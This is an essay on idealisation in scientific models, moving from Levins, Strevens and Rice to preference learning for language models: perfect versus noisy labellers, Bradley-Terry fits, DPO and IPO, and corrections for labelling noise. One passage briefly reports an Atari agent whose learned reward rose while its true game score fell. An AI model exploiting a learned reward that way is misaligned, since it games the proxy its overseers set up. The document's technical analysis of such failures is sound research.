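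Levins thought that whether a simplification is legitimate depends partly on the state of the science. The founders of population genetics knew that environments vary, but they assumed a constant one because they wanted to find out whether weak natural selection could produce evolution at all. A selective advantage that varies between 0.1% and 1% has an effect somewhere between those of a constant 0.1% and a constant 1%, so including the variation would have complicated the mathematics without changing the answer. By 1966 biologists were asking about environmental variation itself, and could no longer assume a constant environment.

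He attacked one problem with several models that shared a biological assumption but simplified in different ways. If the models agreed, he called the result a robust theorem, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers now call the method robustness analysis.

Levins's example is about when a species should specialise. Suppose a specialist insect leaves 2 offspring in wet conditions and 0.2 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves 1 in either. If every insect spends 60% of its life in wet patches and 40% in dry ones, the specialist averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.28 offspring, compared with the generalist's 1.

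Now suppose that whole years are wet or dry. Growth multiplies from year to year, so six wet years and four dry ones multiply the specialist's numbers by 2⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.1. The generalist's numbers stay the same. Uncertainty over time favours the insect with the broader niche, the one that can live in a wider range of conditions.

Levins also built a model with a continuous range of environments instead of two. In that model, a species does best under uncertainty if it spreads its reproductive success over environments in proportion to how often they occur, so a more variable world again favours a broader niche. Both models relied on arguments about what would be best for the species and ignored inheritance, which might prevent a population from reaching that optimum. He therefore added a model with one gene in two versions, in which enough uncertainty also broadened the niche.

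For contrast he gave a theorem that isn't robust. The standard equation for a population x that grows at rate r towards a ceiling K is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

and one can derive from it that faster-breeding species have smaller populations on average. Levins traced this to a side effect of the equation. A high r also speeds the population's fall whenever it exceeds the ceiling, which nobody had meant to assume. If predators remove a constant share h of the population, the equation gains a term −hx, and with a constant ceiling the population settles at K(1 − h/r). Now the faster breeders have the larger population.

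In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993), Orzack and Sober replied that agreement among models proves little. According to Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006), they objected that Levins was offering a way to confirm claims about nature without observing it, and that this works only in unusual circumstances. They also concluded that the idea of robustness lacks a proper definition, as Bycroft reports in *Going Outside the Model* (2010).

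If biologists knew that one of their models was true, anything that all the models implied would have to be true. But they normally know that every model is false, and false models can imply the same thing because they share a mistake. For example, ten models of a falling stone might treat gravity in ten different ways but all leave out air resistance. All ten would imply that the stone gains speed until it lands, which is false if the stone is dropped from high enough.

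Weisberg answered that robust theorems do earn some confirmation, even without direct evidence for them. It is easier to accept the more limited defence that agreement between models shows a result doesn't depend on the assumptions that varied, though it gives no information about the assumptions every model shared. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski, whom Rice quotes in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argue along these lines that if a result stays the same when economists replace self-interest with another assumption about behaviour, self-interest doesn't explain it. Levins added his genetic model for a similar purpose, because his other two models shared an assumption.

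### Falsifying only what makes no difference

The philosopher Michael Strevens proposes a stricter rule for models meant to explain something. In his view, a good idealisation is false only about factors that make no difference to the phenomenon being explained. A factor makes no difference if the phenomenon still follows from a correct causal model after that factor is removed. A false statement about such a factor does no harm, and may even help by drawing attention to its irrelevance.

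According to Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. Scientists often explain this with a model in which gas molecules never collide with one another, although real ones do. When two identical molecules collide head-on, they swap velocities, so one hits the wall just as the other would have. More generally, collisions in a thin gas redistribute momentum without changing the average pressure on the walls. But collisions greatly affect how long a smell takes to cross a room, so the same assumption would ruin an explanation of that.

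Rice objects that many models, and perhaps most, don't divide into a true part that explains and a false part that doesn't matter. One of his examples is the lattice gas, a simulation in which point particles sit on a hexagonal grid. At each step, every particle moves to a neighbouring point in one of six directions. When particles meet and their momentum adds up to zero, they turn 60 degrees. With enough particles and enough time, the simulation reproduces many of the large-scale motions of real fluids. But water has no grid, its molecules aren't points, and they can move in any direction.

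He calls such a model a holistic distortion and justifies it by universality, the fact that physically very different systems can behave alike on a large scale. Physicists can sometimes show why through renormalisation, which repeatedly replaces a detailed description with a coarser one of the same form and removes most of the microscopic details. A lattice gas can then stand in for water because the two differ only in details that don't affect the behaviour being studied.

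A defender of Strevens could answer that the lattice gas gets something right, since its particles conserve momentum when they collide, as molecules do. The shape of the grid also matters, because on a square grid the simulated fluid, unlike water, behaves differently in different directions. But nobody could have discovered this by marking each of the model's assumptions true or false, and letting one particle leave the grid wouldn't improve the model. Where Rice is right, replacing false assumptions one at a time, as Nowak recommended, is the wrong way to check a model.

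Rice's alternative is hard to apply, though, because it needs a mathematical argument that the details don't matter. Physicists have such an argument for some fluids and magnets, but without one there is little reason to believe that two systems belong to the same class. Rice also holds that the physicists' argument depends on treating the number of molecules as infinite, which Norton disputes. Luo and Chua side with Norton, citing later work in which a large finite number is enough.

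### Do idealisations need checking?

In 2004 the philosopher of physics John Earman stated a principle that supports checking idealisations: an effect is not genuine if it disappears when scientists remove them. The endless acceleration of a stone in a vacuum fails this test. Taken too literally, the principle would also rule out boiling, because a finite pot of water undergoes no true jump. It is better to require only what Norton's finite pot provides, a change too rapid to distinguish from a jump.

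Angela Potochnik denies that scientists generally work this way. She describes idealisations as rampant and unchecked. She argues that scientists put little effort into eliminating them or even controlling their influence, and that some idealisations are permanent because greater accuracy isn't the goal.

Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object to the idea that idealisations can be reversed. If an economist had started from a complete description of an economy and crossed things out, she could put them back. But modellers mostly start with something simple and build it up, so they have no fuller description to go back to.

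Luo and Chua accept that nobody has a complete description of anything, but they argue that scientists must still check their models. In their view, scientists may use a simpler model for convenience if they can show that it is close, in the respects that matter for their purpose, to a more realistic one, which may itself be idealised. Luo and Chua describe three ways of making this comparison and give examples of each from physics.

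**Within a model.** Van der Waals' law becomes the ideal gas law when the attraction between molecules, a, and their size, b, are both zero. For one mole of a thin gas, van der Waals' pressure is approximately

p ≈ (RT/V) · [1 + (b − a/RT)/V]

which makes the error of the ideal law easy to read off. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, b − a/RT is about −0.1 litres. The ideal law therefore gives a pressure about 1% too high when the mole fills ten litres and roughly 10% too high when it fills one. Van der Waals' law is itself idealised, since it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres. But it predicts that gases can condense into liquids, which the ideal law doesn't, and it fits measurements better. That is enough to show where the ideal law is safe.

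The perfect symmetry assumed in early black-hole models has no such adjustable quantity. Those models contain a singularity, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. For a long time physicists suspected that the singularity was a result of the assumed symmetry, because matter that falls inwards perfectly evenly all arrives at one point, while less evenly distributed matter might not.

In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved, without assuming any symmetry, that singularities occur. Their theorems rely on more general conditions, including the presence of a trapped surface, which is a closed surface so deep in a gravitational field that even light sent outwards from it converges. Physicists could still doubt that trapped surfaces ever form until 2009, when Demetrios Christodoulou showed that they do under quite general conditions.

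This resembles Levins's method but is stronger in one respect. Levins replaced some false assumptions with others, whereas Penrose and Hawking dropped the symmetry assumption altogether. Still, their theorems identify a singularity by a path through spacetime that comes to an end, and Luo and Chua acknowledge that such a path and infinite curvature don't always occur together. All the models also assume general relativity, so if that theory fails inside a real black hole, their agreement doesn't show what happens there.

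An idealisation can be checked against measurement. The point in the moon's orbit closest to the earth moves round the orbit by about three degrees a month, but calculations from Newton's law of gravitation to a first approximation gave only half that. John Herschel later wrote that the discrepancy had shaken astronomers' faith in the theory of gravity. Alexis Clairaut resolved it without any change to Newton's law. The error came from the simplified calculation, and the additional terms made up the difference when he carried it to the next order.

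Clairaut had at first blamed the law and proposed adding a term to it. A gap between prediction and measurement shows that something is wrong, but not which assumption is responsible.

Friedman advised judging a theory by its predictions. In addition to successful predictions, Luo and Chua want a record of how large the errors are, in what circumstances they occur, and which refinements reduce them.

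Another of their examples shows why a single comparison isn't enough. The Ising model represents a magnet or a fluid as a grid of sites, each in one of two states. In 1964 physicists used it to calculate a number that describes how a gas's pressure varies with its volume near the critical point, where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. They got 5.2. Older theories gave 3, and experiments suggested about 4.2, so the new value was hardly closer than the old one. Better evidence for the Ising model came later, when refinements to both the calculations and the experiments narrowed the gap.

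### Four questions to put to any idealisation

*How large is the error in the quantity of interest?* An error can be trivial in one quantity and serious in another. Suppose a reward model overrates one of two equally good answers by 0.1. At β = 1, it predicts that labellers will pick that answer 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, a difference few people would notice. But if the starting policy writes the two answers equally often and the penalty weight λ is 0.02, the trained policy will write the overrated answer about 150 times as often as the other. Anyone who calls an assumption about labellers harmless therefore has to say whether they mean for the predicted labels, the reward or the policy's behaviour.

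Justifying a false assumption requires specifying the domain over which its error is small. For the ideal gas law, that domain can be given as a range of molar volumes, in litres per mole. For an assumption about labellers, it might be given by the length of the text or the difficulty of the subject. People who rarely make mistakes when comparing two jokes may make many when comparing two proofs. Training also changes the policy's answers, and can move them outside the domain where the assumption was checked.

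*Does the result survive other assumptions?* One can test this by replacing the false assumption with one that is false in a different way or, better, by doing without it. Either way, it is worth listing the assumptions the models still share. Ten theorems about reward models might each allow for a different kind of random error but all assume that labellers have no bias. They would then be no better than the ten models of the stone.

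*Does the limit behave like the cases near it?* It doesn't for Norton's ellipsoids or the carpeted staircase. In Luo and Chua's example from cosmology, spacetime becomes flat as the cosmological constant shrinks to zero, but the energy changes abruptly at zero instead of approaching its value in flat spacetime. The perfect labeller is also a limit, which the Bradley-Terry model approaches as β grows. A theorem about perfect labellers may therefore not hold for someone who makes one mistake in a million comparisons.

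## Labels without any noise

The simplest idealised labeller always picks the better option, however small the difference. Its labels are all correct, but they contain less information about the reward than labels with errors of the right kind, and they can disable the penalty that should keep the policy close to its starting point.

### What unlimited labels determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked how much one can learn about a reward from unlimited data of a given kind. They treat a data source as a function from rewards to data. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them, so a data source determines the reward only up to the transformations that leave the data unchanged. Adding a constant to every score is one such transformation for Bradley-Terry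 labels on answers to one prompt.

Such ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so someone who only wants the best policy can use a reward twice as large as the true one. A data source is therefore good enough for a purpose if every transformation of the reward that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the result unchanged.

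Skalse and colleagues apply this to agents that move between states and earn a reward at each transition. Labellers compare trajectory fragments (stretches of behaviour of any length) by the total reward in each. In Theorem 3.8, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known β. Unlimited labels then determine the reward of every transition except those that can never happen.

The reason is easiest to see in a comparison between one transition and an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. If labellers prefer the transition with probability p, its reward is

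r = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p))

With β = 1, a transition they prefer 73% of the time has a reward of 1, and one they prefer 27% of the time has a reward of −1.

Theorem 3.10 covers perfect labellers, whose labels give only a ranking of the fragments. These labels never determine the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking. In some environments the scale is all that remains undetermined, but in others the spacing between rewards does too, because any change to the rewards that keeps their order and leaves zero at zero produces the same labels.

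The environment matters because longer fragments can help to measure the spacing between rewards. Suppose a robot can pick up small coins and large ones, and a labeller prefers a large coin to two small ones but three small ones to a large one. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a large coin must be worth between two and three small coins. The labeller can't make such comparisons when every episode ends after a single reward.

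### Order without spacing

Suppose a delivery robot finds nobody at home. It can leave the parcel with a neighbour or on the doorstep, where the customer finds it half the time and a thief takes it the other half. Two customers both value a theft at 0 and finding the parcel on the doorstep at 10. The first hates collecting parcels from the neighbour and values that at 1, while the second hardly minds and values it at 9.

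Both customers rank the three outcomes in the same order, so if they label pairs of outcomes perfectly, their labels are identical. But leaving the parcel on the doorstep is worth 5 on average, which is better than leaving it with the neighbour for the first customer and worse for the second. The labels show which outcome is better (ordinal information), but the robot also needs information about how much better it is (cardinal information).

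Imperfect labels can supply it. If both customers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, they choose as follows.

| Comparison | First customer (0, 1, 10) | Second customer (0, 9, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour over theft | 73% | 99.99% |
| Finding the parcel over neighbour | 99.99% | 73% |

Each customer makes more mistakes between outcomes that are close in value, and the formula converts the rate of mistakes into a distance.

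One could also measure the spacing from error-free answers by asking about gambles. The first customer would accept doorstep delivery until the risk of theft reached 90%, the second only until it reached 10%. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this method to define utility. Skalse and colleagues show that perfect comparisons between gambles over whole trajectories determine the total rewards up to their scale and zero point.

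A language model that writes one answer to a prompt may face no such gamble, but the KL penalty still makes the spacing between rewards matter. Suppose the starting policy writes three answers equally often and the penalty weight λ is 5. If the answers' rewards are 0, 1 and 10, the trained policy writes the middle one 13% of the time, compared with 42% if the rewards are 0, 9 and 10.

### A limit of Norton's third kind

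Unlimited Bradley-Terry labels determine the spacing of the customers' rewards for any finite β, however large, but unlimited labels from a perfect labeller, the limit as β grows, do not. Norton's stretched ellipsoid fails in the same way, although neither Norton nor Skalse and colleagues make the comparison. The ellipsoid has a limit, but that limit's ratio of surface area to volume is not the value that the ratio approaches as the ellipsoid is stretched.

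For a dataset of any fixed size, though, a sufficiently reliable labeller is practically indistinguishable from a perfect one, so the perfect labeller can be a good approximation. At β = 1 and a reward gap of 9, about one label in 8,100 is wrong. A set of 1,000 labels for that pair has an 88% chance of containing no errors, and with a gap of 12 the chance is over 99%. The number of labels needed to see one error grows roughly as e^(β × gap).

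The order of the limits therefore matters. The spacing can be recovered at every finite β if the number of labels goes to infinity first, but if β goes to infinity first, the spacing is lost however many labels are collected. A theorem about perfect labellers may describe a small dataset quite well but an unlimited one badly.

Even a small dataset can be enough to make the right decision. Suppose the first customer labels each pair of outcomes 100 times. She will pick the neighbour over theft about 73 times, which suggests a gap of about 1. She will almost certainly pick finding the parcel over the neighbour every time, which suggests a gap of at least about 3.5. The doorstep is then worth at least 2.25 to her, compared with about 1 for the neighbour. Because she makes about 27 mistakes, we can tell that the doorstep is the better choice, which we could not have done from unlimited perfect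 labels.

### The case for studying perfect labellers

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Theorem 3.2). They assume that labellers judge fragments by total reward and never make mistakes, and show that in some environments even unlimited labels don't determine which policies are best. In their first example, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount. Perfect labellers always rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss. Their labels are therefore the same whether the win is 11 or 9, but the risky action is worth 0.5 on average in the first case and −0.5 in the second.

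Their second example involves no chance. In a version with simple numbers, an agent can leave a building by a short route, which takes one step with a reward of −3, or by a long route, which takes two steps. The long route is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1 and worse if each has a reward of −2. Labellers who compare only single steps will prefer a step on the long route in both cases. To tell which route is better, they would have to compare the whole long route with the short one. Skalse and colleagues allow this comparison, but Knox and colleagues compare only fragments of equal length.

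Comparing only fragments of equal length is a problem even with Bradley-Terry noise, because adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes both totals equally and leaves all the labels unchanged. But an agent that loses 1 per step will hurry to its goal, while one that gains 1 per step may avoid the goal forever. Theorem 3.8 avoids this problem only because it includes comparisons between fragments of different lengths, and even with an empty fragment. The shift is harmless for a language model that writes one answer per prompt, since it adds the same amount to the reward for every answer.

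Knox and colleagues model real preferences as noisy, but in an appendix they give four arguments for also analysing noiseless ones. One is that the analysis shows whether the quantity people judge by is informative enough without any information from the noise, which may also indicate how well a method learns when errors are rare. Another is that noiseless preferences can occur, though rarely. This argument is stronger than it looks, because a small dataset can easily contain no errors when the options being compared differ widely in that quantity. They also cite precedents, such as early work on learning from demonstrations that assumed a perfect demonstrator, but precedents show only that the idealisation is common.

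Their best argument is that researchers usually add noise to a model to represent human error, and an algorithm shouldn't need people to err in one specific way. They call such reliance "an undesirable crutch". On this view, the perfect labeller is a benchmark for what one can learn from the ranking alone. Conclusions drawn from the ranking also hold for labellers who get each comparison right more often than not, provided there are enough labels to establish the majority choice. An analyst who also claims to know how far apart the ranked options are must justify a further assumption about how people make mistakes.

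Knox and colleagues prefer to assume that labellers compare fragments by regret, which measures how far the decisions in each fall short of the best available. If the risky action is worth taking, such a labeller prefers it to the safe one even when the risk happens not to pay off. Regret labels therefore determine which policies are best, with or without noise. But labellers must already recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues also studied whether people's labels fit this assumption.

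### Unanimous labels and the KL penalty

Perfect labels cause a different problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Suppose a share p of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and let h be the amount by which training raises the log of the odds of writing A rather than B. If DPO fits this pair exactly, then

h = (1/λ) · log(p / (1 − p))

If the starting policy writes the two answers equally often, p is 80% and λ is 1, the trained policy favours A by 4 to 1. Doubling λ strengthens the penalty and reduces the odds to 2 to 1. But if p is 100%, the log-odds are infinite, and dividing them by λ leaves them infinite. The best policy under the DPO loss therefore never writes B, however strong the penalty is.

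Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this problem and traced it to the log-odds. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 99% to 99.6% adds about as much to its reward as raising it from 50% to 73%. As p approaches 100%, the reward gap grows without limit and the penalty has less and less effect, so in this respect at least, a labeller who almost never errs resembles a perfect one.

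Labels can be unanimous even if the labellers are imperfect. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A 51% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues point out that when there are many possible answers and few labels, some answers will never win a comparison. DPO then pushes the probability of those answers towards zero, even though having so little evidence is a reason to stay near the starting policy.

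They tested this on a toy problem with three actions and one label for each pair, in which the first action beat the other two and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on always choosing the first action at every penalty weight they tried. Large language models are less simple because changing the probability of one answer affects others. Developers can also stop training before any probability gets close to zero.

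A separate reward model may also protect against the problem. Fitting unanimous labels exactly would require infinite rewards, but developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and its scores stay finite. The KL penalty can still counterbalance finite scores. Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting is crucial to keeping the policy near its starting point. If so, DPO loses a safeguard by removing the reward model.

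### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability of winning itself in place of its log-odds. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it, IPO solves the ordinary RLHF problem with a different reward, namely an answer's chance of beating one drawn from the starting policy. (Azar and colleagues allow the rival answer to come from any fixed policy.) This reward can't exceed 1, so unanimous labels have only a limited effect. The loss for each label is

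(h − 1/(2λ))²

where h is now the increase in the log-odds of the answer that the labeller chose. Each label therefore pulls h towards 1/(2λ), and when labels conflict, the best value lies in between.

The table shows the difference for a starting policy that writes only two answers, equally often, with λ = 1.

| Labellers who prefer A | Odds of writing A after DPO | Odds of writing A after IPO |
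|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1.6 to 1 |

With unanimous labels, raising λ to 10 brings IPO's odds down to 1.05 to 1, and lowering it to 0.1 raises them to about 150 to 1, so the developer again controls how far the policy moves. IPO also doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a version of IPO that collects new comparisons during training is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method that looks for a policy no other policy would beat more than half the time.

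*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO restrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the starting policy produces each of two answers 10% of the time and λ is 0.5, which makes IPO's target odds 2.7 to 1. A policy that produces them 0.27% and 0.1% of the time meets this target, but it has moved nearly all of their original probability to other answers, about which these labels contain no information.

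A further problem arises when the starting policy strongly favours the worse answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's loss can then be zero while the policy ranks the pair wrongly. If the starting policy writes the rejected answer ten times as often as the chosen one and λ is again 0.5, the trained policy still writes it 3.7 times as often. Whether this is a defect depends on why the developer added the penalty, because a penalty that limits how far the policy can move will sometimes stop it from moving far enough to correct the ranking.

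*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for setting the same target for every pair, whether the chosen answer is slightly better or much better. When each pair has many labels, disagreement between labellers lowers the effective target for close pairs, as the table shows. With one label per pair, IPO can make this adjustment only by generalising from similar pairs. Perfect labellers never disagree, so even unlimited labels from them would leave the target the same for every pair.

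IPO therefore makes the penalty effective again but doesn't recover the missing information about the spacing between outcomes. Suppose the two customers label the parcel outcomes perfectly, and the developer samples the three outcomes equally often and counts a comparison of an outcome with itself as half a win. Both customers' labels then give theft a score of 1/6, the neighbour 1/2 and finding the parcel 5/6. The doorstep gamble averages 1/2, the same as the neighbour.

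The scores also depend on how outcomes are sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this effect in IPO and DPO. If half the sampled outcomes are thefts and the other two outcomes make up a quarter each, the neighbour scores 0.63 and the gamble 0.56. If half are instead cases where the customer finds the parcel, the neighbour scores 0.38 and the gamble 0.44. The robot should choose according to what the customer wants, but its choice would change with how the developer assembled the dataset.

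### Evidence about the shape of the noise

Concretising the perfect labeller means replacing it with a model of how people really make mistakes, not just adding any noise. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result for noisy labels depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the customers instead pick the wrong outcome one time in ten whatever the options, both will choose the neighbour over theft 90% of the time. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of labels for each pair then gives both customers the same scores, about 0, 1.6 and 3.3, so the information about spacing is lost.

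With other kinds of noise, the labels still contain information about how much better one option is than another, but the Bradley-Terry formula distorts it. In a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, errors in how people perceive each option follow a normal distribution. With suitable units, labellers pick the better option 84% of the time when the gap between the options is 1, and 99.87% of the time when it is 3. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these rates into gaps of 1.7 and 6.6, so the second gap appears about four times as large as the first when it is three times as large.

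Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some set of scores reproduces all the choice rates, fitting with enough data and a flexible enough model will find it. If none does, the fit gives the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones on average, measured by KL divergence. Pairs that appear more often in the data get more weight in this average, so collecting different comparisons can change the scores even if nobody's preferences change.

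One can partly test the Bradley-Terry shape by collecting many labels for each pair among three answers and checking whether the odds multiply as the formula requires. The test needs a lot of data when the gaps are wide. In 100 labels, the expected number of errors is about five at a gap of 3 and two at a gap of 4, which is too small a difference to be reliable. One can't run the test on datasets with one label per pair without further assumptions about which pairs are alike.

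Even if the labels passed the test, the scores could still have the wrong spacing. Suppose a customer values the three parcel outcomes at 0, 4 and 10, but her choice rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the square roots of these values. Her labels pass the test perfectly, and the fitted scores are 0, 2 and 3.2. The doorstep gamble is worth 5 to her, more than the neighbour's 4, but its expected score is 1.6, below the neighbour's 2.

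Pukdee and colleagues prove that labels always fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly if one process generates all the preferred answers and another independently generates all the rejected ones. A developer could do this by using a strong language model for the preferred answers and a weak one for the rejected answers. An answer's score is then the log of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's. The labels fit Bradley-Terry because of how the answers were generated, even though no person has judged them.

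A researcher who wants to learn spacing from mistakes therefore needs a second measure of it, which choices between gambles could provide. Suppose a customer's error rates imply that the neighbour is better than theft by 1 and that finding the parcel is better than the neighbour by 2. She should choose the doorstep as long as the risk of theft is below two-thirds. If she switches to the neighbour at one-third, either her mistakes don't follow the formula or her choices about risk also contain errors, and the researcher can't yet trust the spacing.

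## Random labelling errors

If every pair of answers is equally error-prone, enough labels will show which answer labellers prefer despite random errors. Researchers often defend ignoring labelling noise on the grounds that these errors cancel out, but they still distort estimates of how strongly labellers prefer an answer. When some answers are harder to judge than others, even the order can come out wrong.

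### Flipping labels at random

Suppose a share p of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and every labeller has the same chance ε of clicking the wrong button. A label for A comes either from someone who prefers A and clicks correctly or from someone who prefers B and slips. The share of labels for A is therefore

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If p is 60% and ε is 10%, the share is 58%. In general, slips multiply A's margin above 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the majority still favours the same option as long as ε is below one half.

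A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. The sampling error in a share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)². In the table, a lead counts as detected when it is twice its standard error.

| Chance of a slip | Share for A if 60% prefer it | Labels needed to detect the lead | Share for A if 90% prefer it | Fitted reward gap at 90% |
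|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 58% | 156 | 82% | 1.52 |
| 30% | 54% | 625 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 52% | 2,500 | 58% | 0.32 |

Developers rarely collect 100 labels for one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each answer typically appears in only one comparison. Errors can then cancel only across pairs the reward model treats as similar, and a network flexible enough to memorise individual labels will memorise the mistakes too.

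Even unlimited labels don't restore the reward gaps in the last column. Larger gaps also shrink proportionally more. With 10% slips, a 60% preference loses 20% of its gap, a 90% preference loses 31%, and a 99% preference loses 54%, which takes the gap from 4.60 to 2.11. The fitted gap can't exceed log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, however much better A is.

This changes what the policy does. Suppose the starting policy writes both answers equally often and the penalty weight λ is 1. Without slips, the trained policy would favour the better answer by 9 to 1 for the 90% preference and by 99 to 1 for the 99% preference. With 10% slips, the odds fall to 4.6 to 1 and 8.3 to 1. The developer could restore the 9 to 1 odds by lowering λ to 0.69, but this would raise the 8.3 to 1 odds only to about 21 to 1, so no single value of λ restores both.

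### How often people slip

Christiano and colleagues (2017) assumed that 10% of responses are random, which amounts to a 5% chance of a slip. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) kept this assumption, replacing the Bradley-Terry probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, which is the expression above with ε = 0.05. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their own labellers, so the assumed 5% was at the low end.

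Their agents learnt nine Atari games by first imitating an expert and then training on labels for pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program generated the labels from the game's score, so the researchers could add mistakes at a chosen rate. Mistakes at the human rate had little effect in most games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

This is probably because points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge. Many pairs of clips contain none, so their labels give no information about what earns points. If only 100 of the 6,800 labels in a full run involved a clip with points in it, an error rate of 10% would leave about ten wrong labels spread over several events, with few correct labels for each event to offset them. A developer who counts all 6,800 labels will overestimate how well the errors average out.

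Human labellers also did worse than the program in this game because they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game itself doesn't penalise death. The agent became passive as a result. These were not random slips, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped.

Ibarz and colleagues also found that the reward model's score sometimes rose while the agent's true score fell, especially when labels were noisy. In their main experiments, labellers kept judging new clips throughout training and could mark down the behaviour responsible. A developer who collects all the labels in advance doesn't have this safeguard.

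For most tasks there is no game score to check labels against, so researchers measure how often labellers agree. If two people have the same preferences and each independently mislabels a comparison with probability ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². This is 90.5% for an error rate of 5%, 82% for 10% and 58% for 30%. But the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the error rate, since people also disagree because they want different things and agree because they share a bias.

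Asking the same person the same question twice helps to separate slips from stable differences between labellers. Suppose a labeller agrees with herself 90.5% of the time but with a colleague only 73% of the time, and neither remembers earlier answers. A slip rate of 5% explains the first figure. If the colleague slips equally often, their underlying preferences must differ on about 22% of pairs to explain the second. Extra labels from both would average out the slips but not the differences in preference.

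### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows ε can correct for it. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives a corrected loss for labels that mark a single answer as good or bad. The same derivation works for labels that compare two answers.

Let L(A) be the ordinary loss when the label favours A, and L(B) the loss when it favours B. We want replacements, C(A) and C(B), that equal the error-free loss on average. If the correct label is A, the dataset contains A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, and the reverse holds if the correct label is B. The replacements must therefore satisfy

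(1 − ε) · C(A) + ε · C(B) = L(A)

ε · C(A) + (1 − ε) · C(B) = L(B)

Solving the two equations gives

C(A) = [(1 − ε) · L(A) − ε · L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

and the same formula for C(B) with A and B exchanged. The corrected loss subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label, to allow for the chance that the recorded one is wrong. L can be the usual Bradley-Terry loss or the DPO loss.

Suppose the reward model scores A above B by 3, so that L(A) is 0.05 and L(B) is 3.05. With ε = 0.1, C(A) is −0.33 and C(B) is 3.42. If A is the correct label, the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.33) + 0.1 × 3.42 = 0.05, the same as the loss without slips. For the pair in the table where 82% of labels favour A, the corrected loss is lowest at the true gap of 2.20.

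The correction doesn't remove the need for more labels. The difference between C(A) and C(B) is 1/(1 − 2ε) times the difference between L(A) and L(B), so the corrected loss varies more from label to label. Its variance is multiplied by the square of that factor, which is 1.56 when ε is 10% and 25 when ε is 40%, as before.

Correcting the loss for random labelling errors can also make overfitting worse. If labellers err 10% of the time, even a unanimous preference for A would produce only 90 labels for A out of 100 on average. If 91 favour A by chance, the corrected loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows without limit. This always happens when a pair has a single label and the network can fit each pair separately. A developer therefore has to regularise the reward model or let it learn only from patterns that many pairs share.

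The correction also depends on knowing ε in advance, and overestimating it is more dangerous than underestimating it. For the pair with 82% of labels favouring A, assuming 5% slips instead of the true 10% gives a reward gap of 1.78, which is too small but closer to the true gap than no correction would give. Assuming 15% gives 3.11, and assuming 18% makes the gap infinite.

### When the right order is enough

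Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to rank answers correctly but doesn't need to get the gaps between their scores right. If a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores that rank the answers correctly will select the same one. They call correct ranking "order consistency" and propose training for it directly.

If labellers pick the better answer at least half the time, and do so more often as the true reward gap widens, then a reward model that predicts their noisy labels well enough provably also orders most pairs correctly. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions on labellers.

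The guarantee is weak at realistic error rates. It applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of the noisy labels, and is useful only at much higher agreement. If the model disagrees with 1% of labels, the theorem guarantees at best that it orders 60% of pairs correctly. At 5% disagreement the figure is 11%, which is worse than chance, and beyond 6.25% there is no guarantee. Yet if labellers make errors 10% of the time, even a perfect ranking will disagree with 10% of their labels.

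The same conclusion follows more simply if the correct label is the more common one for every pair, there is enough data, and the model is flexible enough to treat pairs differently where it matters.

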